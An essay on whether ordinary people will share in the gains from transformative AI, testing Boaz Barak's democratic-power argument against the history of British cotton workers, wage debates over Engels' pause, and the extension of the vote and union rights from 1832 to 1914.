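# Who benefits from transformative AI: ordinary people's power, institutions and the historical record

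## The argument that ordinary people now have the power to share in the gains

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People also use this comparison to argue about who would gain. Industrialisation eventually made nearly everyone in Britain richer, but many workers waited decades to benefit. Anyone who expects AI to raise output on that scale has to say whether most people would benefit soon, late or not at all. One hopeful answer is that ordinary people now have votes, legal rights, savings, schooling and organisations that the first factory workers lacked, and can use them to insist on a share of the gains.

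Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a short version of this argument in the comments under *You will be OK*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong around New Year 2026. He was replying to a commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, who had pictured an economy stuck in the painful stage of an industrial revolution, with each new model causing more disruption and the returns going straight into building the next one. Barak doubted that a whole economy could run like this, because investors and the public would lose patience. He added that public opinion has much more effect today than the opinions of English factory workers had in the 1700s, so he hoped that things would not get worse before they got better.

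He was not certain this would happen. Growth well above the American average of the past 120 years, roughly 2% per person a year, would make Scandinavian levels of social services affordable in the United States, but he left open whether American politics would deliver them. His hope also depended entirely on keeping democracy. If AI props up authoritarian government, he expected very few winners and a vast majority of losers, and he did not think the technology itself determines whether it will do so. He gave the example of printing, which weakened the state in Europe and strengthened it in China.

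The commenter ended the exchange by saying they were "much more pessimistic" about how governments, citizens and corporations behave, and expected AI to make matters worse by concentrating power. Neither person offered much evidence. But much of their disagreement is about historical facts, so it should be possible to make more progress than they did.

### The argument in steps

Barak made his argument in a forum comment, and its missing steps need to be filled in before anyone can test it. A fuller version has four premises and a conclusion.

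1. AI will greatly raise what the economy can produce. Productivity figures could refute this. If the gains are small, there is little to share.
2. Workers in early industrial Britain waited so long mainly because they had no power over employers or Parliament. Records of wages and output could refute this, by showing that pay lagged for some other reason or that workers elsewhere gained without votes or unions.
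3. Ordinary people in rich democracies have that power now and will keep it while AI spreads. Shrinking unions count against the first half. Signs that AI makes workers easier to replace, or voters easier to ignore, count against the second.
4. People with such power use it, and owners and governments give way soon enough to matter. The relevant evidence comes from places that already had votes and unions when a new technology arrived.
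5. Therefore most people will share in the gains from AI, and sooner than British workers shared in the gains from machinery.

Barak more or less assumes premise 2 and focuses on premises 3 and 4, which the commenter rejects. The conclusion covers only rich democracies. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the countries where the large AI companies pay tax, so a worldwide version of the argument needs another premise about how benefits cross borders. The history of medicines is the obvious place to look for evidence on that.

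### What power an ordinary person can hold

People have some power as individuals. A worker with skills that others need can ask for more pay, and she has more bargaining power if she can leave for another job or live on savings while she looks for one. Knowing what other employers pay also helps her, and legal rights protect her when she asks. Access to AI may let her do work she once had to pay someone else to do.

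Workers' power to share in the gains depends mostly on how scarce their skills are. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson compare American school crossing guards, who typically earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs protect people from collisions, but almost anyone can learn the first in three days, while the second takes years of training. A tool that made air traffic control learnable in three days would take away most of controllers' bargaining power, even if they all kept their jobs.

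Workers can also resist their employer's use of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports surveys of such resistance. The article also cites Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is squeezing wages without reducing the number of jobs. Sabotage may slow an employer down, but it is hard to see how it would raise anyone's pay.

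People have other kinds of power only when they act together, by voting, joining a union, boycotting a product, protesting or owning assets in common. Some of these depend on work more than others. A strike threatens an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, but a person's vote counts the same, and their shares pay the same dividends, whether or not they have a job.

Ordinary people in Britain had almost no collective power in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832 and that workers had no legal right to bargain as a group.

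| Form of power | British textile worker, 1800 | Worker in a rich democracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Almost certainly none | Yes, like nearly every adult citizen |
| Bargaining as a group | No legal right | Legal right, which few private-sector workers in the US use |
| Leaving a job | Easy while weaving boomed, hard afterwards | Easier, usually with some unemployment benefit |
| Savings | Little or none | Very uneven, plus public pensions |
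| Schooling and information | Often little | Long compulsory schooling, pay data online |
| The new machines | Small ones at home, large ones in owners' factories | AI by subscription, from the companies that own it |

The modern worker's advantage in the last row of the table is smaller than it looks. Cotton spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that the poor had the small hand-powered jennies and the rich had the patent machines. A person who rents a chatbot from the company that trained it might make a similar complaint.

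Workers' bargaining power is also weaker than the law suggests. In the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether "working class" still means anything in a country with very small private-sector unions and 8 or 9 percent of workers in manufacturing. Acemoglu conceded that a politics built on unions and industrial workers no longer fits. He would define the working class as everyone who lives mainly on pay. That is most of the population, which helps in elections, but the group is mixed, with no organisation of its own and no obvious way to strike together.

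### Two conditions for shared gains

Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson, would accept premise 2 only in part. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises workers' pay. David Ricardo held that belief in 1819 but had abandoned it by 1821. MIT's *Who will benefit from AI?* (2023) reports a lecture that year in which Acemoglu said the bandwagon is "not a force of nature". On his account, pay rises with productivity when two conditions hold: the technology has to raise workers' marginal productivity, and workers need enough countervailing power to claim a share of what it produces.

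Marginal productivity is the extra output from one more worker. It matters for pay because an employer gains from hiring another person only if that person adds more than the wage. News reports usually give average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a workshop sells everything it makes at a fixed price of £1 a unit, and competition sets everyone's pay at what the tenth worker adds.

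| | Before the machine | Machine takes over most tasks | Machine takes over fewer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with 9 workers | 92 | 147 | 141 |
| Output with 10 workers | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Average output per worker | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Extra output from the tenth worker | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Wages as a share of sales | 80% | 20% | 60% |

When the machine does most of the work, average output per worker rises by half and pay falls from £8 to £3. If the workers refuse to take less than £8, the employer lays some of them off. With a machine that does less of the work, pay rises to £9, but wages fall from 80% of sales to 60%. For wages to stay at 80%, the tenth worker would have to add £12 to sales.

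Economists long tended to overlook the possibility that output per worker could rise without raising the marginal product of labour, partly because they used a convenient formula. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the general level of technology, the marginal product of labour is (1−a)·Y/L. This is a fixed fraction of output per worker, so the two have to rise together. Automation in effect shrinks the fraction, because machines take over tasks that people used to do.

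New tasks for people have the opposite effect. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies into five kinds. Some make the worker faster, as a powered cable stripper does for an electrician, and others improve the tool itself, as an upgraded model of the stripper does. In both cases pay may rise or fall, depending on how far the price of the work drops. A third kind replaces the worker, like a robot that lays cable. A fourth lets less expert people do experts' work. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter, for example, can read blood oxygen that once took a lab test, which helps the technician but not the lab staff. The fifth kind creates new work, as fibre optics and networked buildings did for electricians, and in their view only this kind clearly helps workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. New work can still pay badly, though.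 Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery.

MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that weavers did well when machines made yarn cheap, but their pay collapsed when machines began to weave.

People need political and bargaining power to share in the gains from technology, even when it makes their work more valuable. Where employers and workers bargain over pay, the firm keeps most of the gain if workers have little bargaining power, and technology that makes workers easier to monitor can weaken their position further. The MIT Stone Center reaches the same conclusion about AI.

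Barak's argument concerns only this second condition. It can still hold if the first fails, but people would then need to receive their share through something other than wages. Voters can tax the workshop's owner and pay themselves a benefit, regardless of how much the tenth worker adds. Barak expects growth to help in roughly this way, which depends more on politics than a rise in wages would.

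### Gain, share and delay

People who disagree about whether workers "benefited" from a technology often mean different things by the word. They may mean an absolute gain, where workers can buy more than before. They may mean the share of the gain that went to workers rather than owners, or how long the gain took. The milder machine in the workshop gives workers an absolute gain but a smaller share.

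In their conversation, Cowen and Acemoglu made points about wages and the labour share that could both be right. Acemoglu said that automation lowers labour's share in the firms and industries that adopt it, but added that this "doesn't mean reduce the wage". Cowen replied that American wages are high and that the labour share, counting pay in company stock, has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent.

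Barak predicts that life will improve vastly, in absolute terms, for most people. His remark about factory workers concerns how long gains take to reach workers, and the British record on this is discouraging. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, who wrote that wages eventually caught up with productivity but that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

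Wealth buys political influence, so the share matters for premise 3, even though it might seem to matter least to someone whose own income is rising. If owners take most of the gains for twenty years, voters may have less power at the end of that period than at the start.

### Market forces and the trouble with steering

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks Acemoglu and Johnson give the market too little credit. Smith's *Book review* of their *Power and Progress* (2023) suggests that British wages may have stagnated because productivity did. He cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose about 12 percent and output per worker about 16 percent. By those estimates, there were not yet many gains for anyone to withhold from workers. The economy-wide average hides the disaster that weavers suffered, but if Crafts is right, workers' lack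 of power explains less of the long wait for higher wages than premise 2 supposes.

Smith's other example, the garment industry in China and Bangladesh, fits the argument less well. Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same British machines while their wages soared, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990 thanks to the same industry. China's workers had neither competitive elections nor independent unions, so strong demand for labour was apparently enough to produce a large absolute gain without countervailing power. Both countries were adopting existing technology and selling to a huge world market, so their experience may not apply to AI, which could reduce the demand for labour. It does suggest that power matters more for workers' share of the gains than for whether they gain at all.

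Smith most sharply criticises the remedy. Acemoglu and Johnson want society to steer invention towards tools that complement workers, but Smith could not find a case in their book of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path for workers' sake. He also doesn't think anyone can tell in advance which inventions will help. Leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Acemoglu's best reply, in Conversations with Tyler, is that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs around their robots and created new tasks, while American firms did not. This shows that companies have some choice in how they use a machine, but not that a government could have made the choice for them. Smith also notes that Japanese manufacturing wages have still fallen since the early 1990s.

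He would rather raise labour's share after the fact, through wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital income, bargaining across whole industries, and worker representation in company decisions. These policies have the advantage of not requiring forecasts, but they do require a majority willing to tax capital, so they depend on premises 3 and 4 at least as heavily as steering does.

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans rejects their assumptions that AI will bring only small productivity gains and that the firms adopting it will mostly be short-sighted about what their workers contribute. He argues that reorganising a business around AI is expensive, so firms do it only where the gains are large. Even so, he is "intensely worried" about how political and business institutions make choices.

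Gans seems to have the stronger argument on productivity. In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to add only about 0.55 percent over a decade to total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. If that is right, premise 1 fails and there will be little gain to share. Acemoglu said that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence. Two months later, in an interview for Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he praised the proofs that AI now produces in mathematics. His low forecast is consistent with that praise only if such ability stays largely out of ordinary work, which is risky to assume.

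Acemoglu's prescription has changed less than his view of the technology. He wants AI that makes workers more effective, a stronger safety net, more redistribution, a review of how the tax code treats capital gains and wages, and limits on the largest technology companies. Critics on the left share some of Smith's impatience with the details. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague". In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions, not experts alone, should direct a technology this important. Gans objects to his idea of confining AI to safe uses because it would leave experimentation in the hands of a few.

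Acemoglu's hope, like Barak's, rests on democracy, but he is less sure that democracy can last. He told Lichtenberg that he does not think a liberal democracy could survive if 50, 60 or 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable. Premise 3 would then fail when people most needed it.

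## Cotton workers in Britain, 1780 to 1840

The evidence from cotton only partly supports the premise that British workers waited so long for better pay mainly because they had no power. Cotton is a good test because machines transformed it earlier than most industries and Parliament investigated it repeatedly, so evidence on pay is unusually good for the period.

### Why one machine helped weavers and the next ruined them

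Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A mule with 100 spindles cut it to 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 hours around 1795. In the early 1790s Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year. At the old rate, spinning it would have taken more than four million people, nearly half the population, each working 3,000 hours a year. With the best machines of 1795, it would have taken about 26,000 people.

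Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, and customers at home and abroad bought far more of it. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13, when it was becoming the country's largest export. Until at least 1806, people wove almost all of this cloth on handlooms, usually at home, so every improvement in spinning raised the demand for weavers. Their number rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, partly because weaving was easy to learn and cost little to start. By some accounts, weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week during the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800. A parliamentary committee put the figure for 1797 to 1804 nearer 27 shillings, still a good wage.

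Economists at the time took comfort from this. They reasoned that displaced spinners had found other work as the trade grew, and that workers displaced by the next machine presumably would too. But the spinning machines had also left people worse off, most of them women. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Nearly all were women, who fitted spinning around farm work and other jobs. By 1851 the new machines had directly created factory jobs for less than 1 percent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them.

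No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider used parishes' replies to the Poor Law commission in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent had little or irregular work for women and another 14 percent had none. He also compared places that the writer Arthur Young had surveyed around 1770 with the same places in the 1830s. Spinning had disappeared from all of them, and half now had little or irregular work for women. This method cannot show how many spinners lost their living, but it does show that a weaving boom in Lancashire did little to help spinners in places such as Suffolk.

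The power loom took over the weavers' task. Early versions were hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s, power looms were up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could make as much cloth as fifteen weavers at home. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

Cloth became cheaper again and sales grew again, but this time machines made the extra cloth. Spinning, the obvious alternative work for displaced weavers, already ran on machinery. Minding and repairing power looms took far fewer people than weaving by hand. Cheaper cloth also did not free up much money for households to spend on other things, because clothes were a small part of their budgets.

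### How far pay fell

Pay in this period is given in old pence (d), with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound. A handloom weaver in 1806 earned almost exactly a pound a week, about twice as much as a factory worker.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
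| Average weekly pay | 201d | 108d |

Average pay in 1806 was (184,000 × 240 + 90,000 × 121) ÷ 274,000, or about 201d. The same calculation for 1820 gives about 108d, a fall of 46 percent. Hardly any of this fall comes from workers moving into lower-paid jobs. If pay in each job had stayed at its 1806 level, the workforce of 1820 would have averaged 199d.

Pay fell slightly more in real terms, because prices rose by roughly 10 percent between the early 1800s and the early 1820s. In 1820, 108d bought about what 98d had bought before. Average real pay in Britain's most innovative industry had halved, and weavers' real pay had fallen by more than 60 percent. Factory workers, whose money wages had barely changed, had lost up to a tenth of their real pay.

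Weavers also worked longer for less. By the 1830s they were thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. One set of accounts covers a family of six near Colne in Lancashire. In 1814 the family could earn 52 shillings a week, which left about 47 for food, clothing and other needs after loom repairs, rent and similar expenses. In 1833 it could earn 12 shillings, which left less than 8. Some of this evidence comes from weavers petitioning for help, who had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

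Acemoglu and Johnson put most of the blame on the power loom, which is convincing for the years after 1820 but less so for the years before. Only 11,000 people wove in factories in 1820. If each power loom then did the work of three handlooms, which is a guess, together they replaced about 42,000 weavers. Yet the number of handloom weavers had risen by 56,000 since 1806. Rates for weaving muslin at Bolton had been falling since about 1800, when there were almost no power looms. The most likely explanation for the early fall is that too many people had entered a trade anyone could learn. Easy entry had spread the gains of the boom widely, but it also left weavers without a scarce skill to sell.

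### Why weavers did not leave

Until about 1815, handloom weavers had no financial reason to take factory jobs, because they still earned more than factory workers. After that, factory work paid more, and by 1820 the difference was about 25 percent.

By then there were too few factory jobs for the hand weavers. Cotton factories added 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, while 240,000 people were weaving by hand. Owners preferred to hire women and children for the new machines, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Factory owners in the same area also agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbour's mill. The government had banned both employers and workers from banding together in this way, but it enforced the ban only against workers. No other industry was growing fast enough to take so many people.

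Many weavers also hated the idea of working in a factory. At home they chose their own hours, and the whole family worked together, with children winding bobbins and wives taking a turn at the loom. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw on heavily, wrote that entering a mill reduced a weaver from a "self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant. People had once seen factories as workhouses for pauper children. Tens of thousands of weavers accepted near-starvation pay to stay out of them, which suggests that wage figures understate what people gave up when they took factory work.

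### Protest, and Ricardo's second thoughts

Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped, but protest returned as pay fell. Andrea Maneschi, a historian of economic thought, writes that the Luddites, bands of textile workers active in the 1810s, frequently broke machines, and that people who had lost their jobs to machines frequently rioted. Weavers also petitioned Parliament about wages. When Parliament did little for them, more of them began to demand the right to vote.

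In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to call for political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. People called the event Peterloo, a bitter reference to the battle of Waterloo four years earlier.

That same year David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, entered Parliament. In 1817 the writer John Barton had told him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he was still telling the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce that demand. But he also sat on the committee on the Poor Laws, which heard from all sides that many workers could not live on their pay, and in his first speech he named inadequate wages as one of the country's two great evils.

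By 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind about machinery. He added a chapter on it to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and admitted that he had supported "doctrines which I now think erroneous". In a letter that June, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour.

Nobody has established what changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think it was the weavers, which fits the dates, since Barton's argument had been available to him all along. How far he changed his mind is also open to dispute. His chapter gives reasons for calm as well as worry, and Mokyr reads him as still expecting higher productivity to increase saving and eventually demand for labour.

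### Engels' pause

Weavers were a small part of the British workforce, so everyone else could have gained rapidly even as weavers were ruined. Friedrich Engels, writing in 1845, thought instead that industrialists had grown rich while the mass of workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) named this pattern in *Engels' pause* and provided its best-known numbers. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

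Allen explains both periods with a model of the whole economy. After 1800 new techniques made labour more productive, but they required more capital, including machines and the houses and streets for a growing urban population. Employers could not easily replace capital with workers. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, compared with 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners collected a growing share of income. By his estimates, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late 1700s to more than 40 percent in the mid-1800s.

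Those profits paid for the investment that eventually ended the pause. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money had to come from property owners:

Investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, and landlords saved a smaller share of their rents. As income shifted towards profits, investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital for the new techniques, wages rose along with output.

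Allen's model produces the pause in wage growth without unions, employers' combinations or voters. Workers in it are paid their marginal product. This makes it harder to argue that workers waited because they were powerless. Allen also argues that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because owners needed the extra income to finance growth. If so, stronger workers might have won higher pay but slowed investment, unless they had saved some of the extra pay or the state had invested for them.

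### Whether there was a pause

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020; journal version 2022), Crafts begins by disputing Allen's numbers. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose 39 percent using Allen's own sources, and that real wages rose 18 percent using Allen's own price index. The gap is therefore 21 percentage points, compared with Allen's 34. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts finds that wages lagged mostly between 1820 and 1840 and had nearly caught up by 1850.

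His larger objection is that there was little growth to share, a point Noah Smith took up. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 percent of workers even in 1851. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam had its greatest effect on British productivity about a century later.

Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 59 percent in 1840, whereas Allen finds that it fell from 56 to 49 percent. Profits still grew, from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but in Crafts's figures this was at the expense of landlords.

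The two men use the same money wages but disagree about labour's share because they adjust those wages with different prices. Suppose a weaver's pay stays at 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. His employer must now sell twice as much cloth to pay him. His wage measured in the cloth he makes, which economists call the product wage, has therefore doubled, while his wage measured in the bread he eats, the consumption wage, is unchanged. The product wage is the right one for working out labour's share, and the consumption wage for living standards.

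This is roughly what happened in Britain. Cotton goods and other exports became much cheaper while food and rent did not, so product wages rose by 40 percent between 1770 and 1840 but consumption wages rose by only 27 percent. Some of the benefit of British machinery went to foreigners who bought the cloth. Allen had only consumption wages. He checked his result against figures in current money, which avoid the problem, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But that check used older estimates of national income that later research has revised. Crafts has the stronger argument on labour's share.

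Historians separately dispute how much living standards rose, mostly because they weight and price bread differently. The economic historian Gregory Clark finds that real wages rose by 51 percent between 1815 and 1851. Charles Feinstein found 21 percent and Allen 25 percent, although all three estimate almost the same path for money wages. Clark at first gave bread and flour less than a fifth of a worker's budget, relying partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen gives them more than a quarter. Clark later raised the weight, but he still estimates the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspects that loaves got worse. Allen uses the recorded price of a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, which is reasonable because Clark has no direct evidence that bread deteriorated.

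### More people, and longer years

Population growth may have held wages down more than machines or employers did. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) estimates that before 1760 the English population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year without pushing real wages down. Industrialisation raised this limit to 1.5 percent. But people were marrying younger and fewer were dying of smallpox and typhus, so population growth rose to the new limit by the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Real wages grew by only 0.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840. In the paper's model, they would have grown by 1.15 percent a year without these changes in births and deaths, enough to double over the period.

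They treat this as a reference scenario, not a firm prediction, because a smaller population might also have invented less. In Allen's model, the pause also vanishes if the population does not grow. But he notes that the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. Population growth also makes "benefit" harder to judge, because wage series leave out both the gain to a family that lost fewer children to smallpox and the loss to a family that moved to Manchester, where in places 33 privies served 7,095 people.

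Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, question how most historians estimate annual incomes, which is to multiply the daily wage by 250 working days. They collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and found that annual incomes grew well before and during industrialisation. Comparing these payments with day wages implies that the working year had lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300, so workers earned more partly by giving up free time. Labour's share still reached its low point during early industrialisation, at less than 60 percent, before recovering to about 65 percent, which they call a "more nuanced version" of the pause. One weakness of their method is that many of these men also received board and lodging, which the study values using one standard basket of goods.

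Crafts brings together the main estimates of how much real pay rose between 1780 and 1840. Output per worker rose by about 38 percent over the same years.

| Estimate | Total rise in real pay | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 0.2% |
| Feinstein's wages, Allen's prices | 18% | 0.3% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.5% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 0.6% |

On Clark's figures, workers' gains outpaced growth in output per worker, so in that sense there was no pause. But even at his rate, someone who worked for 40 years would have ended up less than a third better off, and at Feinstein's rate only about 8 percent better off.

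The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used these findings in December 2025 to argue against people who expect AI to enrich only its owners. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* rejects the claim that average workers waited half a century for their gains, and maintains that there was too little new output for workers or owners to capture. ITIF is right that growth was slow, but profits did rise. It goes too far in rejecting the claim about workers' long wait. Real earnings were only 14 percent higher in 1830 than in 1770, according to estimates by Crafts, whose work ITIF relies on for its account of productivity.

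ITIF also leaves out the handloom weavers, who Crafts notes earned 75d a week in 1770, 276d in 1805 and 75d again in 1830. Their real earnings fell whichever price index is used, and Crafts calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating". He also warns against using the period as a precedent for a rapid labour-saving technology, which counts against optimists as much as pessimists. If AI raises output much faster than steam did, there will be far more to share than Britain had in 1820, but displaced workers will have less time to adjust.

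### What votes and unions could have changed

Slow productivity growth, a rising population and scarce capital explain much of the slow wage growth across Britain as a whole. All three would have persisted even if workers had been able to vote, so workers' lack of power is a weak explanation. Power may matter more for the recovery after 1840, when the capital stock grew and unions and the franchise eventually expanded too.

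A weavers' union could hardly have held up the price of handwoven cloth for long, because newcomers could learn the trade quickly and power looms improved every year. But a Parliament that answered to weavers could have compensated them or paid for their move to other work. Restoring all 240,000 weavers in 1820 to their money wages of 1806 would have cost 141d each a week, or about £7.3 million a year. By comparison, Britain's cotton exports were worth £18.7 million a year in the mid-1810s. Full compensation would also have attracted more people to a shrinking trade. Partial help was affordable and more sensible, but the weavers had no votes to offer in return. In 1835, when a select committee heard their petitions, there were still about 188,000 weavers, and by 1850 there were about 40,000.

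## Votes, unions and factory laws in Britain, 1832 to 1914

By 1914 British workers had much of the power that the handloom weavers had lacked. Most men had the vote, unions could strike legally, elementary schools were free and the state paid pensions. Wages had also been rising for some seventy years. If workers grew richer because they had won power, that would support the hope that people who already have power will share in the gains from AI. The simplest check is to compare the dates of the laws and the pay rises, because a law cannot have caused a pay rise that began before it.

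### The order of events

| Year | Change in the law | Adults who could vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1824–25 | End of the ban on unions, with tight limits on strikes | About 6% |
| 1832 | First Reform Act: votes for better-off townsmen and tenant farmers | About 9% |
| 1833 | Limits on children's hours in textile mills | About 9% |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | About 9% |
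| 1867 | Second Reform Act: votes for many working men in towns | About 16% |
| 1870 | State commitment to schooling for every child | About 16% |
| 1871 | Legal protection for unions and their funds | About 16% |
| 1875 | End of criminal penalties for leaving a job | About 16% |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act: votes for many working men in the countryside | About 28% |
| 1908 | First state pensions | About 30% |
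| 1911 | Health and unemployment insurance | About 30% |
| 1918 | Votes for all men over 21 and most women over 30 | About 75% |

The percentages before 1918 are low partly because no woman could vote in a parliamentary election. In *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (2026), Spychal calculates that women and people under 21 made up about 75 percent of the population. Most men could not vote either. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* estimates that the 1832 act raised the electorate in England and Wales from 366,000 to 650,000, about 18 percent of adult men. Voters also had to declare their choice publicly, where a landlord or employer could hear it, until Parliament introduced the secret ballot, which UK Parliament's chronology dates to 1872.

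Unions gained legal rights just as slowly. In 1824 Parliament repealed the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, which had banned unions. A wave of strikes followed, and in 1825 Parliament passed a stricter law. Workers could still bargain over pay and hours, but courts could jail them for "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone during a dispute. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union. A law of 1871 established that a union was not criminal merely because it restrained trade. On the same day Parliament passed another act that exposed pickets to prosecution, which it repealed in 1875.

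The factory laws came much earlier than workers' votes. The act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children to nine hours a day and teenagers to twelve, and appointed four inspectors to enforce these limits across the country. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers. Mills could hardly run without them, so many men's days became shorter too. Some owners, however, kept the machines going by working people in relays until Parliament fixed the hours of work in the 1850s.

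Hardly any mill workers could vote for the politicians who passed these laws, but they had allies. Acemoglu and Johnson note that for most of the century, factory owners were more directly in conflict with workers than the aristocracy was. Landowners in Parliament could vote for a shorter day in the mills at the factory owners' expense. By 1847 many landowners also wanted to retaliate against manufacturers, who had just helped to end the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices and farm rents high. The weavers found no such allies. People without votes can sometimes win protection when the powerful are divided, but they cannot count on it.

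### Why people with votes shared them

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich minority extended the vote, even though new voters might use it to tax them, because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

Suppose a country has nine poor families, who earn 10 a year each, and one rich family, which earns 200 and has the only vote. In most years the poor cannot organise a revolt, but occasionally a slump or a war gives them the chance. A revolt would destroy half the country's income. The poor would share what remained, about 16 a year each, and the rich family would get nothing.

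When a crisis comes, the rich family cannot refuse to give anything up, because the poor would rather have 16 than 10. It could keep the only vote and pay enough tax to raise every poor family to 20, which would leave it with 110. Or it could give the poor the vote, knowing that they would impose the same tax every year. Keeping the vote looks cheaper, because the rich family could stop paying once the crisis was over, but the poor can see that too. If crises come in one year out of ten, a poor family that accepts the money can expect 20 this year and an average of 11 a year after that.

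| What the poor get | Income this year | Average income in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 16 | 16 |
| Payments in crises only, one year in ten | 20 | 11 |
| Payments in crises only, eight years in ten | 20 | 18 |
| The vote | 20 | 20 |

The poor would turn down payments that could stop once the crisis passed, and would revolt, so the rich give them the vote. The poor accept it because they will still have the vote after the crisis. People would have the same doubt about a promise from AI companies to share future profits, unless it came with something they could enforce.

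Surprisingly, the rich family in the example can keep its monopoly of the vote if the poor are so well organised that they threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, because the poor can then expect the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. Its rulers introduced social insurance in the 1880s but held on to real power until 1918.

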